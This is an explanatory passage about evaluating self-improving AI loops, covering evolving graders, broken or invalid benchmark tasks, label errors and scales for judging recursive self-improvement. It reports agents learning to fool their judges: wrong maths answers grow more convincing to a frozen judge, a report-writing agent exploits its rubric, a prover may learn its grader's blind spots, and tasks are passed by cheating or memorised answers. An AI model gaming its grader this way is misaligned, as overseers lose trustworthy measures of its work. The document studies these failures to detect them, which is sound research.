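The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each grader's accuracy instead of its raw accuracy. For a grader with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how accurate the grader might be. A grader that gets 9 of 10 examples right has an estimate of about 64%, and one that gets 80 of 100 right has an estimate of about 73%. The second grader ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because ten examples are too few to rule out luck.

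When the search replaces a grader, it erases every score that depended on it. An agent whose work is 40% good would score 50% under grader A and 27% under B, so mixing the two graders' scores would favour agents that A marked. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely moved after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped. The search has to mark old agents again after each erasure, so the epochs get longer as the run goes on. Replacements can happen only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which limits the total re-marking to twice the length of the run.

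For papers and for one of the coding benchmarks, the system adds a further pressure. After a replacement, the AI-written work that the old grader had accepted goes into a pool, and later graders earn credit for rejecting it. A grader's score is then

½ × (accuracy on good examples) + ¼ × (accuracy on bad examples) + ¼ × (share of the pool rejected).

Suppose the current grader, A, rejects 20% of the pool, while B rejects 80%. On the labelled examples alone, A would keep its place, with 75% accuracy to B's 74%. With the pool included, B wins by 0.71 to 0.625. Including the pool can therefore promote a stricter grader that is slightly less accurate on the labelled examples. The system also assumes that everything in the pool should be rejected, so if an AI-written paper there deserved acceptance, it would still reward graders for rejecting it.

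### Coding: more lenient rules, then a very strict reviewer

In most of their experiments, Iacob and colleagues compare their system with a similar search whose graders stay fixed. Coding tasks already have automatic tests, so the changing grader there is a code reviewer that gives a second opinion on each patch.

On the Polyglot programming exercises, the best coder from the changing system passed 71.7% of the held-out tasks, compared with 69.9% for the baseline, and its search used between 1.35 and 1.72 times fewer tokens. On DeepSWE, the scores were 82.1% and 75.0%, as mentioned in the opening section. The leads are three tasks out of 166 and two out of 28, and chance could explain both because there was only one run of each kind.

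The system replaced the Polyglot reviewer three times, and the reviewers' written rules became more lenient. The first successor passes a patch when the evidence is balanced. The second ranks correctness above style and fails a patch only for a specific scenario that the patch leaves broken. The third is told not to assume faults because context is missing, and to pass broad mechanical changes if they are consistent. The wording doesn't show how much the acceptance rate changed. But the system promotes graders for accuracy, so if a reviewer rejects too much good code, its replacement should be more lenient.

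On DeepSWE, the automatic tests show which patches the reviewers should have accepted. The table covers 337 patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one judged.

| Reviewer | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers | 89% | 85% | 4 points |
| Final reviewer | 47% | 19% | 28 points |

The final reviewer is far stricter and much better at separating good patches from bad ones. This is the clearest case in the coding experiments of an evaluation getting harder in a useful way. But the reviewer also rejected more than half of the patches that passed the tests.

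Its results also show why accuracy can mislead when the mix of good and bad work changes. Over all 1,181 patches that the final reviewer judged, it accepted 35% of the passing ones and 21% of the failing ones, so its verdicts matched the tests only 46% of the time. Accepting every patch would have matched them 75% of the time, because three-quarters passed. On the labelled examples, which are half good and half bad, accepting everything would score only 50%. The acceptance gap doesn't depend on this mix, so it is better for comparing graders across rounds.

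A rising standard can't explain the coder's 82.1%, however. The search found that coder after only three of the run's 11 reviewer replacements, and the reviewers used up to then accepted nearly every patch, so they gave the search almost no signal. The extra role may have helped in another way. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected code that the coder and reviewer shared, and the first edit on the winning line gave both of them new working procedures. The other obvious explanation is luck, since the score comes from only 28 tasks.

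### Papers: stricter but less accurate

Paper writing has no automatic test, and a fixed grader soon stops being useful. In a smaller experiment that kept the same reviewer throughout, the reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. It judged only 78% of the labelled papers correctly, so the writer's perfect score is weak evidence of the papers' quality.

Iacob and colleagues tested the reviewers from their main runs on 100 held-out papers, half of them labelled as accepted. The best reviewer from the baseline search was right on 88% and accepted 45%. The changing system's reviewer was right on 84% and accepted 42%. After the system added the pool of AI-written papers, it selected a new reviewer that was right on 80% and accepted 32%. Those percentages imply that the new reviewer accepted 31 of the 50 papers labelled as accepted and 1 of the other 50, compared with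 38 and 4 for its predecessor. As with graders A and B, the new reviewer was stricter but no more accurate. The four-point drop in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

The designers wanted this reviewer because the baseline reviewer was too lenient on AI-written papers. The baseline reviewer accepted between 64% and 86% of the AI writers' papers, or 1.42 to 1.91 times its rate for human papers. The new reviewer accepted 29% and 31% of the papers by the system's two selected writers, close to its 32% rate for human papers. Iacob and colleagues conclude that it is equally strict with AI and human papers.

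That conclusion depends on an assumption about the quality of the AI-written papers. Half of the human papers were labeled as deserving acceptance, but no human expert graded the AI-written ones. A reviewer that accepted 31% of them would be much too lenient if only 10% deserved acceptance, and too harsh if 60% did. A grader that accepted a random 32% of all papers would also accept human and AI papers at about the same rate. The acceptance rates also don't match for every AI writer, since the new reviewer accepted only 10% of the baseline writer's papers.

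To compare the writers, Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers judge 100 papers by each writer. The reviewers were a fixed prompt from the company Sakana AI, one from an earlier self-improving system called HyperAgents, one from the baseline search, and the strict reviewer just described. The table gives the percentage of papers each reviewer accepted. The last column leaves out the system's own reviewer.

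| Writer | Sakana | HyperAgents | Baseline | System's own | Mean of four | Mean of other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline writer | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 | 25.7 |
| Co-evolved writer, similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Co-evolved writer, best found | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 | 43.7 |

On the full panel, the best co-evolved writer has an acceptance rate 1.86 times the baseline's. Removing the system's own reviewer from the panel lowers the ratio to about 1.70. With a similar amount of search, the same removal lowers it from 1.78 to 1.64. The gain therefore doesn't come only from the writer adapting to the reviewer it co-evolved with.

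The result could still come from a writing style that language models in general score highly. All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, as did the writers, and differed only in their prompts and surrounding code. A style that GPT-5.5 scores highly could raise all four rates without improving the science in the papers.

### Proofs: a better grader and a mixed result

The proof grader comes closest to grader C. Its first major edit made it harder on bad proofs by giving it a strict procedure of listing the steps a proof needs and checking whether the text proves them. A later edit made it easier on good proofs by telling it to credit valid ones that differ from the reference solution or cite standard results briefly, while still failing proofs with fatal gaps. The grader agreed with human grades better than any other grader in the comparison, at a third of the baseline's search cost.

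It is less clear whether replacing the grader during the search caused this. In a separate experiment with another model, the full system's grader matched the human grade exactly on 67.3% of 548 proofs. In a control search, new graders could still evolve, but one fixed grader guided the search throughout. The grader from that search matched on 65.7%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

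The results for the *prover*, the agent that writes the proofs, are mixed. The table shows the average mark out of 7 on 20 Olympiad problems for the best prover, the baseline's prover and the older, hand-built system.

| Prover | Mean, all three graders | Mean without the system's own grader |
|---|---|---|
| Best co-evolved prover | 4.33 | 4.03 |
| Hand-built system | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Baseline prover | 3.73 | 3.60 |

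The lead over the hand-built system disappears without the system's own grader. The hand-built system also did better when only full marks counted, as the opening section described. A co-evolved prover selected at 38 million search tokens instead of 88 million only tied the baseline at 3.73.

The two means in the top row imply that the system's own evolved grader gave its prover an average of about 4.9. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the 20 proofs, while the other graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. For the hand-built system, all three graders gave full marks to 11. The evolved grader may be right, since its rules credit valid proofs that other graders might reject as too brief. But the same pattern would appear if the prover had learned which errors that grader misses. People would have to mark the disputed proofs to find out which explanation is correct.

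In the robot experiment from the opening section, both the tasks and the scoring standard changed, without any learned grader. Once the search added obstacles, the scoring also gave more weight to keeping direction and less to speed. When the agents then wrote rewards for jumping, the robot's body reached an average height of 36.5 centimetres, compared with 30.6 when the search used only plain walking. The gain suggests that varied training tasks help with a new task, but it doesn't show how much harder each stage was.

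### What fixed labels guarantee

Iacob and colleagues prove a limited version of the rising bar. If the system tests every candidate grader on all the labelled examples and replaces the current grader only with one that scores higher, accuracy on those examples increases with every replacement. With 100 equally weighted examples, there can be at most 100 replacements, because each new grader must get at least one more example right.

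In practice the system only has estimates of each grader's accuracy on the labelled set. If each estimate is within η of the true value, replacing the grader can lower accuracy by at most 2η. If the estimates are within three percentage points, a new grader could be up to six points worse than the old one. When a pool of accepted work is part of the score, the standard also changes between epochs, and the maximum loss grows by the size of that change.

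The theorem doesn't cover strictness. Replacing B with C would raise accuracy from 74% to 93% and the share accepted from 32% to 53%, so the rule allows a change that makes the test easier for every agent. The theorem also doesn't cover the agent's own work. On DeepSWE, the reviewer's cautious score on labelled patches rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, but the reviewers kept accepting nearly everything the coders wrote.

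Iacob and colleagues state that their cautious scores are comparable across epochs only when they rest on the fixed labelled examples. The scores of the paper writers and provers do not, so they can't be compared in this way. A writer's acceptance rate could fall from 60% to 40% after the grader is replaced even if its papers had not changed, and a chart joining the two figures would wrongly suggest that the papers had got worse.

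The labels also limit how much a grader can improve. The designers think that noisy or biased labels let graders drift, and that even good labels, which keep graders accurate, confine them to distinctions the labels already make. A paper reviewer that matched its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in the original accept and reject decisions. In their account of the project, Iacob and colleagues suggest getting past this limit by adding other objectives, such as the pool, and using the labels as a guardrail instead of the target.

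That is reasonable, but we can't use the old labels to tell whether a grader has become more accurate than they are or has become worse. The strict paper reviewer lost four points of accuracy on the old labels. Its designers still count it as an improvement because of how it treats AI-written papers, which the labelled set doesn't contain. Only new labels for such papers could show whether the designers are right.

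### An unchanged grader can become easier to satisfy

The calculations with graders A, B and C assumed that a grader treats an agent's bad work like any other bad work. Training against a grader can make this assumption false, because the agent may learn what kind of bad work the grader accepts.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a language model with 4 billion parameters answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. The model then trained to produce more of the kind of answer it accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the model's accuracy. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

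Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade answers to 128 questions, from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. Because the judge was frozen, a lower standard can't explain the increase. The wrong answers had become more convincing, which made the same grader an easier test. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the mismatch between approval and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by three points.

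A judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the possible gap is larger when accuracy is lower. If 20% of answers are right, the gap can reach 80 points. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model started at about 84% correct, and after training the judge's pass rate exceeded the model's accuracy by only 9 points. An agent near the limit of its ability makes many mistakes, so a loop that keeps raising difficulty keeps giving its grader many wrong answers that it could pass.

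Stricter grading gave little protection. Zhou used a panel of three models from different developers and accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel is at least as strict as each of its members, yet it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. When the model trained against the panel, it accepted 73%. The original judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that instructions to judge conservatively helped on average across ten judges, but the effect on rejecting wrong answers ranged from a gain of 22.7 points to a loss of one point.

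Changing the procedure worked much better. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. If a judge works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets problems wrong itself. This judge could solve 93% of the problems. A weaker model that judged code did slightly worse under the new procedure, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

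Papers and most software have no single answer to match, so Zhou's procedure doesn't apply to them directly. One DeepSWE reviewer did something similar by writing a checklist from the task description before it saw the patch. It judged only one failing patch during the search, which it accepted, and one case is far too few to show whether the idea works for software.

### When the judge learns from the agent

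A judge that keeps learning from the agent's output adds another source of error. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) built a system small enough to measure exactly. One small neural network, the agent, produces sequences of four symbols; another, the judge, scores them; and a hidden formula gives the true quality of all 4,096 possible sequences. The table shows average results at the end of training, with the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality in the last column.

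| How the judge changes | True quality of the output | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the output after every update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never changes | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Learns after every tenth update | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with corrections from a few labelled examples | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Corrected continuously with the true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

In the first condition, true quality barely improved after the first round, while the judge's scores rose throughout. A designer who looked only at those scores would have thought the system was steadily improving.

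Freezing the judge kept it much closer to the truth but barely improved the output. Letting it change slowly did better, and adding a few labelled examples helped a little more. Sarr suggests that slower changes give the first network time to explore before its output narrows to a few sequences. This fits the Red Queen Gödel Machine's use of frozen epochs and labelled examples, but we can't tell from networks this small how language models would behave.

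### Evolving a metric from ten examples

Sometimes a designer has no grader to start from. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves one by combining small detectors, each for a particular flaw. The search rewards combinations that agree with ten labelled examples and, on unlabelled work, with a consensus. A separate labelled set, kept out of the search, serves as a check. While the metric evolves, an agent uses it to improve its skills.

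They judge the metric by the agent it produces. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, the agent's held-out gain was 88% to 110% of what it was when correct answers, or the best available rubric, guided the same process. This test is more useful than asking whether the metric became stricter, because a grader in a loop exists to produce better agents, but it doesn't show that the evaluation became harder.

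A metric that gets all ten labelled examples right could still be wrong on up to 26% of similar items, at the 95% confidence level. Zhang and colleagues found that without the safeguards tied to those examples, the metric became a detector with no useful content. Even with safeguards, the agent learned to exploit the rubric for reports. An independent judge detected this, and one detector fixed it. Another judge, which took the task into account, then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

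*DecoEvo* (2026) alternates between improving a rubric and improving an agent. It checks the rubric for missing requirements, and compares answers that received similar scores to find differences the rubric missed. Adding a missing requirement will often make a rubric stricter, while separating answers that had tied can widen the acceptance gap without lowering the average score. A new version of the agent must beat the previous one by a set margin under the same rubric, so a change of rubric can't be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

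### Telling a changed grader from a changed agent

A grader can also change unintentionally, for instance when a company updates the model it runs on. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes how to detect this by setting aside a fixed group of human-labeled items and having the current grader score one of them at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in these scores must come from the grader.

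A designer can tell how the grader has changed by having it regrade enough items already known to be good or bad. If it accepts fewer good items and fewer bad ones, it has become stricter. If it accepts more good items and fewer bad ones, it has become more accurate. If it accepts about the same share of each but its verdicts on individual items change, it has only become different.

Fixed items won't reveal that an agent has learned to fool an unchanged grader, because the agent didn't write them. To detect this, people have to label a sample of the agent's latest work. In Zhou's experiment, labeling 50 answers from the end of training would have been enough, because the judge would have accepted about 47 of them and only about 10 would have been correct.

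## Telling a harder test from a broken one

A grader that accepts bad work makes a test look easier than it is. The opposite fault, a task that even good work can't pass, is easier to miss in a loop meant to produce harder tasks, because the designer expects scores to fall.

### Thirty broken tasks in a hundred

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. A program then replaces them with 100 tasks meant to be harder, and the agent passes 40. Inspection shows that 30 of the new tasks are broken, so no correct answer can pass them. The agent passed 40 of the 70 valid tasks, or 57%. Harder tasks account for about 23 of the 40 percentage points it lost, and broken tasks account for the other 17. In log-odds, difficulty rose by 1.10, but counting the broken tasks as failures inflates the increase to 1.79.

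This comparison assumes that the original test was sound. If ten of its tasks were also broken, the agent had passed 80 of 90 valid tasks, or 89%, and the real drop was 32 points. A designer who audited only the new test would miss those broken tasks and get the comparison wrong.

Broken tasks also cap the score. If a share b of the tasks is broken, no agent can score above 1 − b, and a score of s corresponds to s/(1 − b) on the valid tasks. In the example, the cap is 70%. A later agent that passes 63 of the 70 valid tasks would score 63%, only seven points below the cap, though the score seems to leave much more room for improvement.

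Broken tasks accumulate in loops that retire mastered tasks, because no agent ever masters a broken one. Suppose each round replaces 20 mastered tasks in a 100-task test, and one in ten new tasks is broken. Each round then adds two broken tasks and removes none, so after ten rounds they make up 20% of the test, even though the task writer's error rate never rose.

The agent fails every task that rejects correct answers, so a designer can estimate how many there are by reviewing a random sample of its failures. In the example, a sample of 20 of the 60 failed tasks would contain about ten broken ones. That gives an estimate of 30 broken tasks in the whole test, with a standard error of about six.

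Broken tasks are not the only source of false difficulty. The table lists the main ones.

| Cause | How it arises in a loop | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | The task writer earns more when the agent fails more | A reference solution fails too |
| The stored answer is wrong | The agent in training supplies the answers | Several strong models agree on a different answer |
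| The instruction is vague | The task writer relies on details that the instruction leaves out | Sensible attempts fail on unstated requirements |
| Time or memory runs out | Tasks grow while the limits stay the same | Attempts stop at the limit and succeed with a higher one |
| One model's failures decide which tasks stay | The loop keeps whatever the current agent fails | Models from other developers do much better |

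### Wrong answers and invalid questions in R-Zero

R-Zero stores the Solver's most common answer to each mathematics question as the label. Huang and colleagues checked the labels of 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed were always right.

| Questions from | Accuracy of the round-1 Solver | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59% | 79% |
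| Round 2 | 53% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 47% | 63% |

The round-1 Solver never changed, so Huang and colleagues conclude from its falling accuracy that the questions got harder. But the labels also got worse. By round 3, a model that answered every question correctly would match only 63% of the labels, and training would penalise the other 37% of its answers.

The same thing happened in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), its estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. But labels don't always get worse as tasks get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that starts with some easy problems whose answers are known and then labels harder ones itself. Over three rounds, its labels became more accurate while the problems it selected became more difficult.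 However, it chose those problems from an existing collection, while R-Zero writes its own questions, some of which have no correct answer.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for longer and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge samples of 200 questions. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. The rest had faults such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions.

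R-Zero's difficulty filter, which keeps only questions on which the Solver's answers partly agree, made this worse. After filtering, only 27.6% of the round-5 questions were valid, so the filter kept invalid questions about 1.7 times as often as valid ones. The filter probably removes ambiguous questions on which the answers scatter completely, as Huang and colleagues intended. But an invalid question can also split the Solver's answers between two or three readings, and the filter keeps it because the answers partly agree, as they do on a question of medium difficulty.

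Some of the Solver's fall from 59% to 47% in the table above may come from worse questions rather than harder ones. When a question has no correct answer, the Solver and GPT-4o are both guessing and will often disagree.

To measure how much invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them for the second set while trying to keep their difficulty the same. After training, the model given the repaired set averaged 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The model given the original set averaged 46.5, barely above the untrained model's 46.2. The repairs may have improved the questions in other ways too, so validity might not explain the whole difference.

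The R-Quest system first trains the Solver to reply INVALID to faulty questions, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. It then penalises the question writer when most of the Solver's replies are INVALID, and discourages repeated questions. From round 4 to round 10, at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions were valid. In round 10, its benchmark average was 51.9, while R-Zero's had dropped to 34.6.

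A validity filter of this kind can also reject valid questions. On 297 held-out questions, the final Solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its reported accuracy implies that it rejected about 40% of the valid ones too. That test used one reply per question, while the loop takes a vote over nine. If the valid questions it rejects tend to be the hard ones, the filter removes real difficulty as well as questions that only seem hard because they are invalid.

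### Tests that reject correct solutions

Careful human screening doesn't remove all the broken tasks either. In each SWE-bench problem, the model must write a code fix that passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what a second review found. It covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

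- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct fix doesn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so fixes that used any other name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.
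- The other seven had various other flaws.

If no model could pass any of the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so the leading model would have had less than three percentage points left to gain. The cap is approximate because the engineers called these problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and nobody audited the other 362. The 59.4% rate also can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed.

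Some models passed flawed problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Passing a broken task can therefore be evidence that the answer was in the training data, and a score can rise above the cap without any improvement in programming.

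On a fixed test, flaws like these affect every version of an agent, so they shrink real gains more than they create false ones. A changing test is more vulnerable because, if the share of flawed tasks grows from round to round, the test will seem to get harder even when the valid tasks are no harder than before.

### Difficulty that comes from the environment

A task can be possible in principle, yet everyone may fail it because of the test conditions. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on experience contributing to and reviewing for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its main rule is that difficulty should come from the problem, not the environment.

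In one of Bercovich's own tasks, the agent must install Windows XP inside an emulator. The installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, so the agent has two hours. With a 20-minute limit, every agent would fail, however capable. An automatic loop can easily cause this problem by writing longer and longer tasks without changing the default limit. The computer-use agents in CUA-SEE, for example, were close to their 50-step limit by the fourth round.

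Memory and processor limits cause similar trouble. Bercovich considers it unfair to restrict memory or processing power without telling the agent, and warns that a task built around tight limits may pass on one machine and fail on an almost identical one. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own machines.

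The guideline also describes several ways in which a task's author can add false difficulty:

- The author's solution goes straight to the fault, because the author put it there. An agent has to find it, and the files may contain no clue. Bercovich looks for solutions that investigate the system before changing it.
- The instruction demands a complicated output format, so agents fail over a dollar sign or a misplaced heading.
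- The tests check how the agent did the work, for instance which software library it installed, instead of whether the result is right.
- The task repeats the same work on more files. Bercovich thinks this makes a task bigger without making it better.

These are one reviewer's opinions, and the guideline doesn't measure how much each fault changes pass rates. The last point is also debatable, because when Fan and colleagues evolved command-line environments, adding steps lowered the pass rate more than their other kinds of edit did. So longer tasks can be harder, but they may test stamina more than insight.

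Time limits are also a legitimate part of a test when speed matters, but it is a mistake to call the test harder without saying that the limit caused the drop in scores. Bercovich recommends finding the cause by running an agent on a task five times and reading the logs of its failures. In one case, GPT-5 kept getting stuck in a text editor that it had opened but could not operate. That is a real weakness, but it is unrelated to the problem the task was meant to pose.

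### Tests built from one model's failures

The last cause doesn't require any broken tasks. Around 2020, several groups tried to prevent saturation by building tests from examples that a strong model got wrong. The Dynabench platform asked people to write examples that would fool a reference model. Its documentation argued that ordinary benchmarks saturate and can be deceiving.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accepted those complaints but not the remedy of collecting a model's failures, which they called "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A benchmark built this way omits skills the model has mastered, even though the task still requires them. It also rewards new models for differing from the old one, even if they are no better.

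Suppose agents A and B each pass 80 of 100 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If a designer builds a new test from the 20 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores about 80%, although the two are equally good. A self-improvement loop that hardens its test this way would record a large improvement whenever it replaced A with B.

Later in 2021, Phang, Chen and colleagues, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how serious this is. They used an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each example, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. They filtered four language benchmarks this way with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on the remaining examples.

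The filtered tests were harder for almost every model. On one benchmark, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. So selecting one model's failures finds examples that other models also fail.

But the models' ranking changed with the choice of filtering model. Nearly every model dropped several places on the test built from its own failures, and none rose. Chance was bound to reorder the models somewhat once all the scores were close to guessing, but chance alone would not push models down so consistently on their own tests. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped to build it.

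The same study found that stronger filtering models left more examples on which human labellers had disagreed. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidate questions have a wrong stored answer, and the filter keeps only the questions on which a model's answer is marked wrong. A model that answers 80% of the sound questions correctly leaves 19 of those and all 5 bad ones, so 21% of the test is wrong. A model that answers 95% correctly leaves about 5 sound questions and the same 5 bad ones, so about half the test is wrong. As the agent improves, broken questions make up a larger share of those it fails, even if the task writer makes no more mistakes than before.

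Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Its makers tested every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). Experts spent only a few minutes checking each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review the whole exam. They found that 668 questions were sound as released, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. The table gives accuracy before and after the repairs on questions without images. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or stored answer changed.

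| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The changed questions had looked like some of the hardest in the exam, but once repaired, they were easier than average for every model in the table. The models had also been much too confident on the faulty versions, so high confidence in an answer marked wrong may be another sign of an error in the key.

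The errors lowered the models' scores but hardly changed their order, so the uncorrected exam can still be used to rank models, but it looks harder than it is. The score gains from the repairs may be slightly too large, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence when they made them.

Using several models to choose tasks, as CUA-SEE does, reduces the bias against any one of them. It doesn't remove tasks with wrong reference answers, which every good model will appear to fail.

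### A checklist, in order

The cheapest checks come first, so that most broken tasks drop out before the expensive ones.

1. Run a reference solution under the same conditions that the agents face. If it fails, the task or its environment is broken. A pass is weaker evidence than it looks, since SWE-bench's narrow tests accept the original fixes they came from. A second solution, by someone who has seen only the instruction, will expose many narrow tests and missing details.
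2. Submit an empty solution, which should fail. Environment evolution requires both this check and the previous one before it accepts a task. A stricter version tells an agent to cheat. Bercovich cites an audit in which more than 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks could be passed by cheating.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the stored answer work it out independently. Good places to start are tasks on which strong models agree on a different answer, and tasks that prove much harder than a difficulty predictor expected. A person should make the final decision, because models can share a mistake.
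4. Rerun the failures with, say, twice the time and memory. If the pass rate goes from 40% to 55%, the limits were responsible for at least 15 points.
5. Test a model from a different developer that had no part in choosing the tasks. If it does as well as it did on the old test, the new one is probably harder only for the agent in the loop.
6. Wait for a later agent to solve the task, then read how it did so. An agent that remembered the answer or exploited the grader hasn't shown that the task is sound.

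### When nobody can solve the task yet

Most of these checks depend on someone being able to do the task. If nobody can, there is no reference solution to run and no independent answer to compare. Allowing more time or trying a second model usually doesn't help, because the pass rate stays at zero. A later agent may show whether the task is broken, but nobody knows when. Submitting an empty solution is the only check that works as before, and it can't show that the task is possible.

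If the task is to prove a theorem in Lean, a proof checker helps with part of the problem, because the designer can trust any proof it accepts, even if no person could have found it. The checker can't determine whether an unproved statement is true, so a false one may stay in the test indefinitely and look extremely hard. The designer can have agents try to prove the negation as well, and remove the statement if they succeed. If agents prove a famous open problem in two lines, whoever translated it into Lean usually made a mistake. If agents can prove neither the statement nor its negation, the designer still doesn't know whether the task is possible.

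The designer can give a stronger guarantee by choosing an answer, hiding it, and building the task around it, for example by multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors. The task is then certain to have a solution, and anyone can quickly check a proposed one, even if no agent can find one. Absolute Zero does this in some of its tasks by hiding a program's input and asking the solver to find an input that produces the given output. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how the environment validates each proposed task and supplies a correct solution.

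However, a task with a hidden answer can be solvable and still be useless as a test of reasoning. If a program scrambles its input like a secure code, no agent will solve the resulting tasks in a reasonable time, and failing them is not evidence of poor reasoning. The method also requires someone to construct the answer in advance, which nobody can do for a scientific discovery or for software that no one yet knows how to write. Until someone succeeds at such a task, it should not count as evidence that a test has become harder.

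## Judging a claim of recursive self-improvement

Even a harder test with no broken tasks doesn't show that a system improves itself recursively. That description covers several claims, which place different requirements on a difficulty measure. Showing that an agent is still improving requires a difficulty ordering that holds from round to round. Showing that its improvement is accelerating also requires a scale on which a gain of one unit means the same everywhere. Showing that the system has become better at improving itself requires comparing an earlier and a later version of the improver, the mechanism that proposes and selects changes.

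### One history on three scales

Suppose that in round 1 an agent passes half of the tasks that take people two minutes, and by round 4 it passes half of those that take 16 minutes. Its designer sorts the tasks into levels, and the tasks in each level take people twice as long as those in the level before.

| Round | Human minutes for tasks it passes half the time | Level of those tasks | Pass rate on two-minute tasks |
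|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 95% |

All three columns rise in every round, so each shows that the agent kept improving, but the apparent pace depends on the column. The gains in minutes are 2, 4 and 8, which looks like acceleration. The gain in levels is 1 each round, which looks like steady progress. The pass rate rises by 23, 15 and then 7 points, which looks like a slowdown.

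None of the columns is wrong. "Twice as fast" compares two differences, so it needs an *interval scale*, on which equal differences have the same meaning. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but a temperature rise twice as large as another stays twice as large. Converting levels to minutes preserves only the order, so a gain that is twice as large as another in levels may not be twice as large in minutes.

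The ability scale of item response theory is one such scale, as long as the model fits the tasks. A designer can also check whether a speed-up on one scale also appears on another. Gains that grow in levels will also grow in minutes, because the conversion to minutes stretches the upper end of the scale. For the same reason, even constant gains in levels can grow in minutes. On METR's time horizons, a constant doubling time means steady progress in levels, and progress in levels speeds up only if the doubling time shrinks.

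### Five claims and the evidence they need

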